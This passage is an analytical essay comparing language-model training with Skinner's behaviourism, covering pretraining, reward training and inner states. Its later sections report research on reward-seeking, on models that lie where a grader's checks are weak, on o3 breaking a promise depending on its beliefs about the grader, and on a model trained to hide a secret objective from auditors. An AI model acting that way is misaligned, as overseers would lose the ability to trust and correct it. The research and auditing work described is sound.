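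Wu and colleagues compared models trained on the reactions of people who feel incapable with models trained on the reactions of people who feel capable. On factual questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. The researchers had predicted this from Beck's theory before testing it. They had also predicted that models trained on "worthless" reactions would state a need of their own less often, and this too held in all five sets of models tested.

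These results fit Betker's view quite well, since ten models of different sizes and families acquired much the same disposition from the same few hundred sentences. The study also shows that researchers can sometimes forecast an unexpected effect of fine-tuning, which is harder than explaining it afterwards. But only some of the predictions from Beck's theory held. "Unlovable" reactions had no clear effect on behaviour, and models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, contrary to prediction. The belief also wasn't stronger in the situations it concerned. Wu and colleagues note that their results can't distinguish Beck's theory from others that divide beliefs about the self in the same way. Six of the ten models were trained with only one seed.

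The format of the data also mattered. The researchers presented the same sentences in four formats. In one Llama model, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 as the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 as entries in a diary of thoughts, and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. Someone who searched the data for expressions of incapability would find the same number in each version.

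### Built-in structure made of earlier data

The ten models had different designs, but all of them had read a great deal of human writing before Wu and colleagues touched them. The researchers suggest that models may have absorbed from such text some of how people's beliefs organise what they say. If so, the models agreed partly because they had similar pasts. Written out for a model that goes through both stages, the formula for the final weights becomes

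pretrained weights = training procedure (pretraining text, prediction error, design, seed 1)

final weights = training procedure (fine-tuning data, fine-tuning objective, pretrained weights, seed 2)

To someone who studies only the second line, the pretrained weights are built-in structure, as a pigeon's genes are to its trainer, although most of what the weights contribute comes from earlier data. Betker could say that emergent misalignment is no objection to his claim, because the whole dataset includes the pretraining text. That reply is correct but, like Skinner's appeal to the environment of the species, it makes the claim less interesting, because "the dataset" then means trillions of tokens rather than the few thousand examples that a developer chose. The reply also doesn't explain why some of Yang and Park's models were better at the mixed questions, since they all had the same pretraining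 data and the difference was built in by chance.

van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that training a language model is a kind of evolution. They distinguish it from learning, which depends entirely on experience, and from the maturation of an inborn language faculty, which is how Chomsky's tradition sees childhood. On their account the random starting weights supply variation, and each adjustment of the weights is a small mutation. The environment is an archive of human text, and the pressure to predict the next word does the selecting. They estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years to read what GPT-3 trained on, which is closer to evolutionary time than to a childhood. If they are right, a language model's grammar is comparable to what a child is born with, and the model's success is no evidence that a child could learn grammar from experience.

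Pretraining doesn't fit Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro's own definition of evolution, which is blind variation and selection in a population over generations. It usually adjusts a single network, and the adjustments aren't blind, because the training procedure calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro treat all the possible settings of the weights as the population, but those settings don't exist side by side and compete. The argument from scale also doesn't apply to networks trained on a child-sized amount of text, such as those in the BabyLM competition.

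Pretraining resembles evolution more in its role than in how it works. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts with a learner that already generalises in certain ways, as Skinner did with his pigeons. But pretraining works more like childhood, because a single learner changes gradually with each experience and acquires many particular facts, which genes don't supply. Unlike evolution or childhood, pretraining can leave a complete record. For Pythia, the record shows which text the model was trained on and in what order.

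### Do models drift back?

The Brelands found that their animals' trained behaviour gave way to instinctive ways of getting food. If pretraining is like evolution, one might expect fine-tuned behaviour to give way to habits from pretraining. This parallel is an interpretation, not a finding of the researchers whose results bear on it.

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) gives some evidence that pretraining influences which answers a model favours after fine-tuning. The researchers used requests with many acceptable answers and tracked a model's probabilities from the base model through each stage of fine-tuning. The base model already favoured a few answers, and each stage concentrated more probability on them. One model family's favourites also predicted where another family's answers would concentrate, which suggests that the favourites come from the language data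 and not from a particular design. The evidence is weaker for the most open-ended requests, such as naming a random colour, because the researchers couldn't identify the base model's favourites and used the average after the first stage of fine-tuning instead.

The effects of fine-tuning also tend to weaken outside the situations it covered. Wu and colleagues trained their models to reply as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they gave the models another role or none, the shift towards the trained belief was 44% to 88% as large. The Qwen student's preference for wolves almost vanished without its usual opening instruction. Tice and colleagues pretrained some models with good examples of AI conduct and others without them. The two groups still behaved differently after the same fine-tuning, which had included little about that conduct.

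These results show that pretraining still governs behaviour that fine-tuning doesn't address or only weakly affects. Instinctive drift was stranger, because the pig gave up a learned behaviour that still brought it food. The closest equivalent would be a model that learns a rewarded behaviour and then loses it to a habit from pretraining while the same reward continues. None of these experiments shows this. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a few contrary examples in fine-tuning largely overrode what the model had learned from documents about following a charter. A deployed chatbot also can't drift as the pig did unless its developers keep training it, because its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

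## Is reward in machine training what reinforcement was for Skinner?

Of all the stages in training a language model, fine-tuning by reward looks most like Skinner's work with pigeons. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes answers with high scores more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning, a name that comes from Skinner's vocabulary. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, call it "a behaviourist learning system" in its formal structure. A 2025 preprint, *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner’s Approach to Language?*, goes further, claiming that language models show that a learner can acquire language from experience, and that reinforcement "plays a crucial role in this process". If so, Skinner was right that reinforcement shapes speech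 as well as lever-pressing.

### Fluent before any reward

The order of training counts against this claim. A base model is already fluent after pretraining, when nobody has yet scored what it writes. GPT-2 did well on tests of grammar without any reward training, and the networks that learned from child-sized amounts of text had none either. *Brain-AI convergence* attributes the GPT models' grammar to learning from errors in predicting the next word.

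The best evidence that reward changes a model's grammar comes from Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*. People often choose the wrong verb when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb, as in "The dog with the cats are". The researchers gave sentence openings of this kind to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model and one trained on human feedback, and asked each to choose "is" or "are". Across nine types of sentence, the base model's pattern of accuracy did not correlate with the human pattern (−0.04), but the feedback-trained model's did (0.86). Feedback made the model more like people but less grammatical, lowering its accuracy on sentences like the dog example from 0.97 to 0.28.

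The comparison rests on only nine averages, and the researchers say only that feedback was "seemingly" the main difference between the two models. The task was also given as an instruction, which base models follow unreliably. But even if the result is sound, it doesn't support the preprint. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that the errors were already in the pretraining text, and that human raters may have unconsciously preferred answers containing them. They write that feedback "amplifies latent potential" and does not create new behaviour. Skinner also held that reinforcement can strengthen only what a learner already does. But he thought that a speaker's repertoire was built up by a long history of reinforcement, whereas the model acquired its repertoire by learning to predict text.

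Feedback may still matter to people. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite three experiments by Frinsel and colleagues (2024), in which learners of an artificial language mastered a pattern like the one that relates "Mary gave the book to John" to "Mary gave John the book" only after being told when they were right or wrong. They add that a child can learn how well it has spoken from a smile or a request to repeat something, even if nobody corrects its grammar. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* mentions the common counterargument that children often ignore corrections. This evidence bears directly on Skinner's theory, independently of language models.

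### One step of reward training

The simplest method of training by reward uses the policy-gradient rule. A policy is a system's tendency to choose each possible act in each situation. After the system has acted and received a score, the training procedure applies

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the act

The gradient contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the logarithm of the act's probability changes as that weight increases.

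Suppose a system can do two things, A and B, and has one weight for each. Both weights start at 0. The probability of A is

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two weights, so A and B are equally likely. The system happens to do A and gets a reward of 1. The gradient for A is 1 − P(A) = 0.5 for the weight a, and −P(B) = −0.5 for b. With a step size of 1, a becomes 0.5 and b becomes −0.5. The new probability of A is 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.61), or about 0.73. A second rewarded A would raise it to about 0.82. If the first reward had been −1, the probability would have fallen to 0.27, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing.

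The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier and carries no information about why the act deserved it, or whether it did. If the grader gives 1 for both A and B, the rule strengthens whichever the system happens to do. Over many trials these effects cancel out on average, but in a single run a few early accidents can leave the system with a marked preference. Skinner's pigeons acquired odd rituals in a similar way, when food arrived regardless of what they did.

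### Can prediction count as reinforcement?

A defender of the preprint might answer that pretraining is reinforcement too, with the text rewarding correct predictions. There is some mathematical support for this. The objective in pretraining is the negative log-probability of the token that came next, so each step changes the weights by

step size × gradient of the log-probability of the next token

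Training a network to predict the next word uses the policy-gradient rule with the reward fixed at 1. If A and B are the only possible next words and the text continues with A, one training step raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.73, just as a reward of 1 for choosing A would.

Wechsler, Shearer and Erk (2025), in *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning*, point out a similar equivalence in an older psychological model, where the probability of an act is its share of all the payoffs so far. If every success has a payoff of 1 and every failure 0, an act's total payoff is the number of times it has succeeded. An act with 30 of the 40 successes then has a probability of 75%, whether one explains this by reinforcement or by frequency. In their account of how grammar emerges, speakers count the utterances they have witnessed, including other people's.

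But Skinner defined a reinforcer as a consequence of something the learner did. In pretraining, the text supplies the next token, and the learning rule makes that token more likely whatever the network would have chosen. Pretraining would be reinforcement in Skinner's sense if the network guessed a token and received 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, it would be right about once in 50,000 guesses and would learn nothing from the others. The average update would be the pretraining update multiplied by the probability the network already gave the right token, so it would learn least from the least expected tokens. Pretraining works as well as it does because the network gets the right answer every time, and calling it reinforcement hides this.

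Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, finds Pavlov a better match than Skinner for text prediction, which he compares with classical conditioning, where an animal learns what follows what. He compares learning from reward with operant conditioning. He also warns that almost any learning can trivially be described as a response to some evaluative signal. The achievement was finding signals precise enough for a network to learn from in practice. Chomsky's charge that Skinner's terms were empty also applies to a concept of reinforcement broad enough to cover every kind of learning.

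Rothschild thinks the behaviourists deserve some credit. Skinner and others expected one gradual learning process to work across very different abilities, and training by small corrections does work for vision, language and games. He adds that these successes depend on network designs that go well beyond anything the associationists imagined.

Some behaviour analysts also apply the vocabulary to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. ABAI's *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory* claims that each step in human problem-solving provides conditioned reinforcement for the step before, and that reasoning models replicate this process. Conditioned reinforcement works through a past association with other reinforcers. The description is fair when developers score each step during training. It doesn't fit a model answering a user's question, because the weights stay the same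 and no step becomes more likely next time.

### What reward strengthens

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily want reward, although textbooks usually describe such training as learning to maximise it. In the example above, the system never received the reward as an input. After it acted, the training procedure changed its weights. The reward strengthened whatever in the system had produced the act, but whether the system will ever aim at reward is a separate question.

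If a robot gets a reward whenever it reaches a certain goal, and that goal is the only red object in its surroundings, it would earn the same rewards whether it sought red things, that particular place or reward itself. Turner concludes that selection for reward does not favour the robot that seeks reward over the other two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a similar case, in which a video-game agent got a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin shows whether an agent seeks the coin or just runs to the right, whereas the properties that controlled the remark "Dutch" are not so easy to tell apart.

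Turner also argues from a parallel with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more copies of their genes, but it didn't produce animals that aim to do so. So a process that selects for something doesn't necessarily produce things that pursue it. Skinner had made the same point about the spider and its web. Both hold that a consequence can shape behaviour without being its purpose, so Turner is closer to Skinner here than the people he criticises are.

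One objection is that the argument covers only some kinds of system. A program that predicts the results of its possible actions, and searches for the one with the highest predicted reward, does aim at reward in a straightforward sense. Turner wrote mainly about policy-gradient methods and allowed that others might differ. Varied training also weakens the parallel with the red object. A tendency to seek red things helps a robot in one room, but working out what the grader rewards would help a system trained on mazes, sonnets and computer programs with every task. Turner grants that this could strengthen thoughts about reward, though doing what each task requires would earn the same scores.

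The evolutionary parallel has a further weakness, which led Turner to amend his view in 2025. Early animals had no concept of genetic success, so selection could not have strengthened a desire for it. Turner had assumed that a machine would know nothing about reward at the start of reward training. But a pretrained language model has read about rewards, graders and machines that care only about reward. It may therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen them if they come before high-scoring answers. A commenter in the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggests that a prompt like "solve this task" may be enough to trigger such thoughts, because it resembles school, where people get marks.

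Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reward training will not, by itself, produce a system that reliably skips the task when doing so earns a higher score. He distinguishes reward-seeking from the cheating that developers often see, such as a program that contains the answers to its own tests. A model can exploit a badly written test without aiming for a high score.

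### Do models reason about how they are scored?

Some models do reason about their graders. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Written reasoning is unreliable evidence of motive. A model might write "to get a higher reward" because it has picked up the phrase from its pretraining text, because reward serves some other aim, or because reward is what it is after. It might also act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs and measured what happened to the behaviour. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks that described a grader who prefers feature f of a program and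 a developer who prefers its opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Then they calculated

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the developer prefers f

Suppose the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. The test sets the grader's preference against the developer's because a model given only documents saying that graders like f might use it to please the user, or because the documents had brought f to mind.

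They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points during its training by reward, before any safety training. The gap grew between the early and late versions, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, against each other. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then needed it to finish the job. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

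The method passed two checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one the developer. On a set of short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter. In the second check, a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit less deeply.

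This is good evidence that reward training can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks will earn reward. It is less clear how far the result extends, since the main trend comes from one training run without the safety training a released model would get. The result also doesn't refute Turner's claim, because Turner's standard is much stricter. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, even if it wants approval only as a means to something else. The post *Demand characteristics* makes a related distinction between knowing that a reward signal exists and being driven by it.

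Other evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of a model's internal signals detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* notes that models in everyday use don't behave as if they were always seeking a score. Both could be true if thoughts about grading arise mainly when a task looks like a test.

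### Rewards that see only behaviour

Behaviourists tried to explain behaviour without looking inside the learner, and most developers reward AI systems without looking inside them. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what can be seen from outside, such as a system's acts or their results. Human ratings and automatic checks of a program both count. He thinks such rewards will eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances not to.

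He reasons that a grader can penalise only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. Following the rules sometimes earns less than breaking them, whereas following them unless you can get away with breaking them is consistently rewarded. Suppose an undetected lie earns 1, a detected lie −1 and an honest answer 0, and the grader detects 90% of lies. If the system can't tell which lies will go undetected, lying earns −0.8 on average and training reduces it everywhere. If it can tell, training reduces lying where the checks are good and increases it where they are poor. A weak check then works as the light did for Skinner's rats, by signalling when a behaviour will be rewarded.

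The argument therefore depends on whether the system can recognise a weak check. One reply is that plain honesty is a simpler rule and so easier to learn. Byrnes answers that game-playing programs readily learn rules with exceptions, for example that ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous unless they turn blue. Another proposal is to give the system false opportunities to misbehave and penalise it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the gates open and unguarded, he will leave, because he has learned which attempts fail and still wants to get out. But the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, so the comparison doesn't show that a system trained from the start with good checks would acquire a wish to escape them.

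Byrnes presents the argument as a reason to expect trouble, not as a proof, because training may fail to find the strategy that scores best. He applies it mainly to future systems that would get most of their competence from reward. Today's language models, he says, get most of theirs from pretraining, and training on human ratings makes them more polite but slightly less capable. He worries more about rewards from automatic checks, because models trained on them have often lied and cheated. The finding that o3's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader fits that worry, though it came from invented scenarios.

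Rewards don't have to be behaviourist, meaning based only on outward behaviour. Researchers have given game-playing programs a curiosity reward, which depends on how new something is to the program as well as on what the program does. Byrnes believes that human drives such as the wish to be liked also depend on signals inside the brain. He adds that curiosity would make a powerful system harder to control, so basing rewards on more than outward behaviour doesn't guarantee better results.

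### What machine reward keeps and what it drops

Reward training keeps the core of Skinner's concept. The learner emits an act, a consequence follows, and similar acts become more likely in similar circumstances. Reward training can also reproduce Herrnstein's matching law. If two acts bring average rewards of R₁ and R₂, the policy-gradient rule pushes towards the first in proportion to R₁ − R₂ and stops only when the averages are equal. Suppose a pigeon's left key delivers 40 reinforcers an hour and its right key 20. If the pigeon divides its pecks equally, each peck on the left brings twice as much reward on average, so the rule would shift pecks to the left. The shift stops when two thirds of the pecks go to the left key, the proportion Herrnstein found, because a peck on either key then brings the same average reward.

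Machine training drops Skinner's test of what a reinforcer is. A developer writes down the reward beforehand, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply, but a reward need not be a reinforcer. Developers often subtract a baseline, the reward the system normally gets, before applying the rule. If the baseline is 0.5 and act A earns 0.3, the multiplier is −0.2, and one step lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.45, even though the reward was positive. Rothschild notes that dopamine signals in mammals' brains also follow the difference between the reward and what the animal expected.

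Extinction depends on the baseline too. Under the plain rule, an act that is no longer rewarded keeps the same probability, because a reward of 0 changes no weights. With a baseline, a missing reward acts like a penalty and the act becomes less likely, as pecking does when the grain stops. The rule has no equivalent of deprivation. Grain reinforces a hungry pigeon's behaviour but not a full one's, while a reward of 1 enters the formula in the same way however many rewards the system has already had.

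The pigeon also sees and eats its grain, so it can learn about the grain as well as about pecking. Pigeons that pecked a lit key even though pecking lost them food had learned that the light predicted food. Reward normally affects a network only by changing its weights, and the network learns about graders mostly from text.

Animals also learn from far fewer trials than most machine reinforcement learning requires. Skinner could shape a pigeon's peck in minutes. *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) argues that the usual methods of machine reinforcement learning resemble evolution more than operant conditioning, because they need a great many trials and produce brittle behaviour. That comparison is fairest for systems that start from random weights. A pretrained model may need far fewer trials, because it can already produce most of the behaviour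 being rewarded.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also drops Skinner's neglect of what happens inside the learner. *Reward is not enough* (2022) quotes and rejects the claim that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism by letting a system build and use an internal state. It argues that states, actions and rewards correspond too closely to stimuli, responses and reinforcers. Eponon and colleagues also think that reinforcement learning inherited the exclusion of internal structure. They are right about how developers usually define the problem, but not about the learning rule that solves it. The gradient runs through every weight that helped to produce an act, so the same reward for the same act can change two networks in different ways. A grader who sees only the act can't tell how the reward changed the network.

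## If the training history is known, is there any need to look inside the model?

A grader can reward a network without knowing how the reward changes it. Similarly, in *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior*, part of *Science and Human Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), Skinner accepted that inner states exist but argued that a science of behaviour can leave them out.

### Deprivation, thirst and drinking

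Suppose we say a man drank a glass of water because he was thirsty. If "thirsty" only means that he was inclined to drink, we have described one fact twice. Skinner found this mistake in many everyday explanations, such as that a man smokes a great deal because he has the tobacco habit, or that a professor went to the wrong classroom because his mind was absent. Someone who says that a chatbot flatters its users because it is sycophantic makes the same mistake, unless they have evidence of sycophancy other than the flattery.

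Thirst may instead be a real condition of the body that results from going without water and causes drinking. Skinner argued that a scientist can still ignore it. If deprivation reliably produces thirst and thirst reliably produces drinking, then deprivation reliably produces drinking, and a scientist can study that relation directly. He wrote that facts about thirst might clarify the relation but could "in no way alter it".

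Skinner also had practical reasons for not explaining behavior by inner states such as thirst. Scientists could seldom observe thirst directly. Some inferred it from the drinking, which made the explanation circular, and others inferred it from the deprivation, so they still needed the history. They could produce it only from outside, by withholding water or feeding the animal salt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skinner also objected to explanations that presuppose what they are meant to explain. If a man reaches for something because he thinks of it as a wallet, we still have to explain why he thinks of it that way.

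### The theoretician's dilemma

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel quoted Skinner's passage as one source of this argument and saw that it applies far beyond psychology. An astronomer starts with instrument readings for a pair of stars, works out their masses and velocities, calculates the force between them and predicts later readings. According to the argument, the masses and forces are unnecessary whether or not the theory works. If the theory connects the earlier readings with the later ones, a law could apparently connect them directly, and if it doesn't, the theory has failed.

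Sometimes the argument is right. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, because some wood is very heavy and a hollow iron ball can float. We can remove the exceptions by using specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume. A ball that weighs 500 grams and takes up 1,000 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.5, less than water's 1, so it floats. But we could compare the ball's weight divided by its volume with the water's and never mention specific gravity.

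The logician William Craig proved that for any theory meeting very mild conditions, one can construct a second theory that mentions only observable things and has exactly the same observable consequences. But his method turns all these consequences, in one wording or another, into basic assumptions, and the list of assumptions is infinite. Hempel thought that such a theory would be practically unmanageable and would suggest no new ideas.

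He also showed that Craig's method could lose useful predictions. In his simple example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the air around it is hotter. Other substances have some of these properties, and the theory doesn't say which observations would prove that a lump is white phosphorus. So no observation can be strictly deduced from the others, and Craig's method would leave only truisms. But a chemist who finds all five properties in one lump will reasonably conclude that it is white phosphorus, and predict that it will catch fire in air hotter than 30°C. That prediction depends on a hypothesis about what the lump is.

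Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later found the general picture of theories behind the paper misleading. The phosphorus example doesn't depend much on that picture, since it only requires that a guess about something unseen can connect one set of observations with another.

### What the inner state adds

Skinner himself conceded the most important point against his argument. He wrote that independent information about thirst would let us predict drinking without knowing the history, and that such information would be preferable because it concerns the present. In symbols,

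P(act | history, inner state, situation) = P(act | inner state, situation)

If we knew a system's whole inner state, knowing its history would not help us predict what it will do next. For people this is an idealisation, because nobody can measure the whole inner state. For a neural network with fixed weights it holds almost exactly. The network computes its output from its weights and the input, regardless of how the weights came about. A network trained on trillions of tokens and a copy of it give every next token the same probability for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences.

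Training history is a weaker guide to what a model does when chance affects training. Skinner's argument makes an exception for a "weak spot" in the causal chain, where the outside cause does not fix the inner state, and chance in training can create one. Yang and Park's small models had the same data and objective, yet some did far better than others after the same further training. Someone who knew everything about the data could not have predicted which models would do well.

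Inner states also help when many causes produce many effects through the same state. Suppose ten treatments make a rat thirsty and thirst has ten signs. A scientist who links each treatment directly to each sign needs 100 relations, while one who links them all to thirst needs 20. If the second scientist finds a new sign in rats that have gone without water, she can predict it in rats that have eaten salt. If the prediction fails, she has learned that the two treatments do not produce the same state.

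The path from history to act may also be too long to follow without the inner state. For a language model, the relation that Skinner wanted to study directly connects trillions of tokens to a single answer. That relation exists, but the only general way anyone knows to calculate it is to train the network and run it. Ilyas and Engstrom's forecasts started from changes in the data, but their method calculates how each example affects the final weights. A law that connected the data directly to every answer would be possible in principle but useless in practice, like Craig's infinite list.

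### Reading, altering and rerunning

In 1953 Skinner could say that nobody had a way to alter neural processes directly at the right moment in an animal's life. Researchers can do this to an artificial network at any time. They can copy every weight, record the internal signals for any input, change some of those signals and see what the network does. Blank and colleagues weakened a student model's acquired liking for an animal in this way. Researchers can also keep the training text and retrain with one change, as Tice and colleagues did when they removed the text about AI.

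Few people can do all of this to the models that matter most.

| Kind of model | Can outsiders read the weights? | Can they read the training data? | Can they repeat the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot behind an interface | No | No | No |
| Published weights, such as Llama or Qwen | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| Fully open, such as Olmo or Pythia | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can pay for it |

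Cost limits the developers too. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their pretraining runs with other seeds, although their model was far smaller than a commercial one. Developers who have a complete record of the training data also don't necessarily know what is in it. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need more than 30,000 years to read the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3. Developers search and sample the text instead, so they find mainly what they thought to look for. Similarly, having a model's billions of weights is not the same as knowing what they do.

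Skinner's argument still partly holds when the aim is to control behaviour. He wrote that even if someone learned to change inner states directly, people would go on controlling behaviour from outside in many areas, and those methods would still need study. Developers still shape their models mainly through examples and rewards. Skinner also held that an inner cause "is no explanation of behavior until it has itself been explained", in a passage from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation. If a researcher finds the signal that makes a model flatter people, the developer will want to know which part of training produced it.

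### Testing behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes behaviourism as a doctrine, that the sources of behaviour lie outside the organism, from behaviourism as a looser attitude, that any claim about a mind needs behavioural evidence. Much current work on AI adopts only the looser attitude. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents (systems that take sequences of actions in an environment) as behavioural scientists study people and animals, by observing what the agents do, changing the circumstances, and working out what strategy would explain the result.

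They criticise judging agents by a single score. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by finding out what the seller values and the other by making threats. In their notation, M(π) is the score of an agent π, and φ(π) is some property of interest, such as its strategy. If two agents have the same score but differ in φ, we cannot work out φ from the score. A good behavioural test B must give different results for any two agents that differ in φ.

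One example comes from robotics. A very simple controller that moves a robot's legs rhythmically and ignores its sensors did about as well on the standard walking tests as controllers trained by reward. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working. In another example, Cherep and his colleagues changed the prices, ratings and sales prompts on web pages before shopping agents saw them. The agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers are.

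Such tests can reveal a disposition without any record of training, which makes them valuable to outsiders. But the requirement on B is hard to meet. A tester has to think of situations in which two agents would differ, and agents that agree in every tested situation may still differ in the next, like the rules that fitted every observed setting of the four switches. An agent that can recognise a test is a worse problem, since it may behave well only when tested. One lesson Cherep and colleagues draw from the history of psychology is that attending only to inputs and outputs limits understanding, and they expect tests to find patterns that other researchers then explain by looking inside the model.

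Other writers go further and apply Skinner's own doctrine, radical behaviourism, to neural networks. Skinner regarded thoughts as behaviour that happens inside the skin and obeys the same laws as other behaviour. On this view, a network's internal signals are covert behaviour, and a prompt sets the occasion for a response as the light did for the rat. A long answer is a chain in which each word helps to prompt the next. The network's behaviour depends only on its learning rule, capacity, initial wiring and training data. These writers conclude that looking for the exact structure behind a behaviour is futile, because many structures would have produced it under the same pressures.

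The list is complete, but it includes the capacity and initial wiring that Chomsky complained Skinner had left out. The argument about structures works for behaviour that all of them share, but fails where they differ. They differed in Yang and Park's models, some of which formed better maps of the cities than others from the same training data.

### What an inner state is about

Some philosophers think the history also matters because it determines what an inner state is about. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske started from learning of the kind Skinner studied. Suppose some state in a rat's brain tends to occur when a light is on. Pressing a lever is rewarded only when the light is on, so learning connects that state to pressing. The state comes to control the rat's movements because it indicated the light, and Dretske held that this gives it the function of indicating the light.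 On his account, if a reflection later triggers the state, the rat has mistaken the reflection for the light.

On Dretske's view, an accidental exact copy of the rat would press the lever at the same moments, but its brain states would not be about anything, because nothing had given them a function. The same would be true of a network that got the right weights by luck. Knowing the history would not help us predict the next act, but we would still need it to say what the network was representing. A critic can reply that a difference that never affects behaviour is of no interest to science. Dretske answers that the history explains why this inner state, rather than another, drives the behaviour.

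Language models are a hard case because many of them were trained only on text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) recounts Bender and Koller's story of an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to take one islander's place, but it has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller argue that it doesn't know what "coconut" means.

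One answer starts from the finding that some language models have similar internal signals for similar colour words, such as "violet" and "purple", so that the arrangement of the signals roughly mirrors that of the colours. Williams warns against concluding that the models represent colour, because such resemblances are easy to find and may be coincidences or by-products of patterns in the text, which themselves mirror the world. A resemblance gives an internal state content only if the system uses the resemblance and this use explains why the system succeeds at some task. Rats meet this condition if, as several models of navigation suggest, they plan routes with brain cells whose connections match the layout of places. Williams thinks that language models might meet it too, but that experiments are needed to find out.

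This makes content depend on what the model succeeds at, which for many networks is what training rewarded. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that fine-tuning on human preferences can give a model's states functions that concern the world, and that pretraining alone may do so in limited domains. How well this works presumably depends on the raters. Training favours states that track the facts if raters check them, but if raters reward whatever sounds right, it favours states that track what people find convincing. We could tell which happened only from a record of the ratings.

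### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret aim and tested how well investigators could find it. They first trained it on invented documents about reward models, the programs that imitate human raters and score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 flaws in these programs, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that they had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

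Four teams that knew nothing about the training then looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to find its cause. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic.

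The result shows that conversation alone can be a poor way to find a disposition that a model has learned to conceal, at least for one team on one occasion. It doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the three successful teams had both and the fourth had neither. The data were also unusually informative, because the documents described the flaws in plain English, and real training text seldom describes the motive it will produce. Investigators who find a motive in the data still have to check what the model does, since Baines and colleagues' model kept endorsing its charter in conversation after a few contrary examples had largely stopped it from following the charter.

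Behaviour was more revealing when investigators could change the format of the conversation. Marks and colleagues tried eight techniques in a follow-up, this time already knowing the model's secret. The model did not reveal it when writing as the assistant, but could reveal it when they had it write the user's side of the conversation, which ordinary chat services don't allow.

### Using a model's signals to forecast its training

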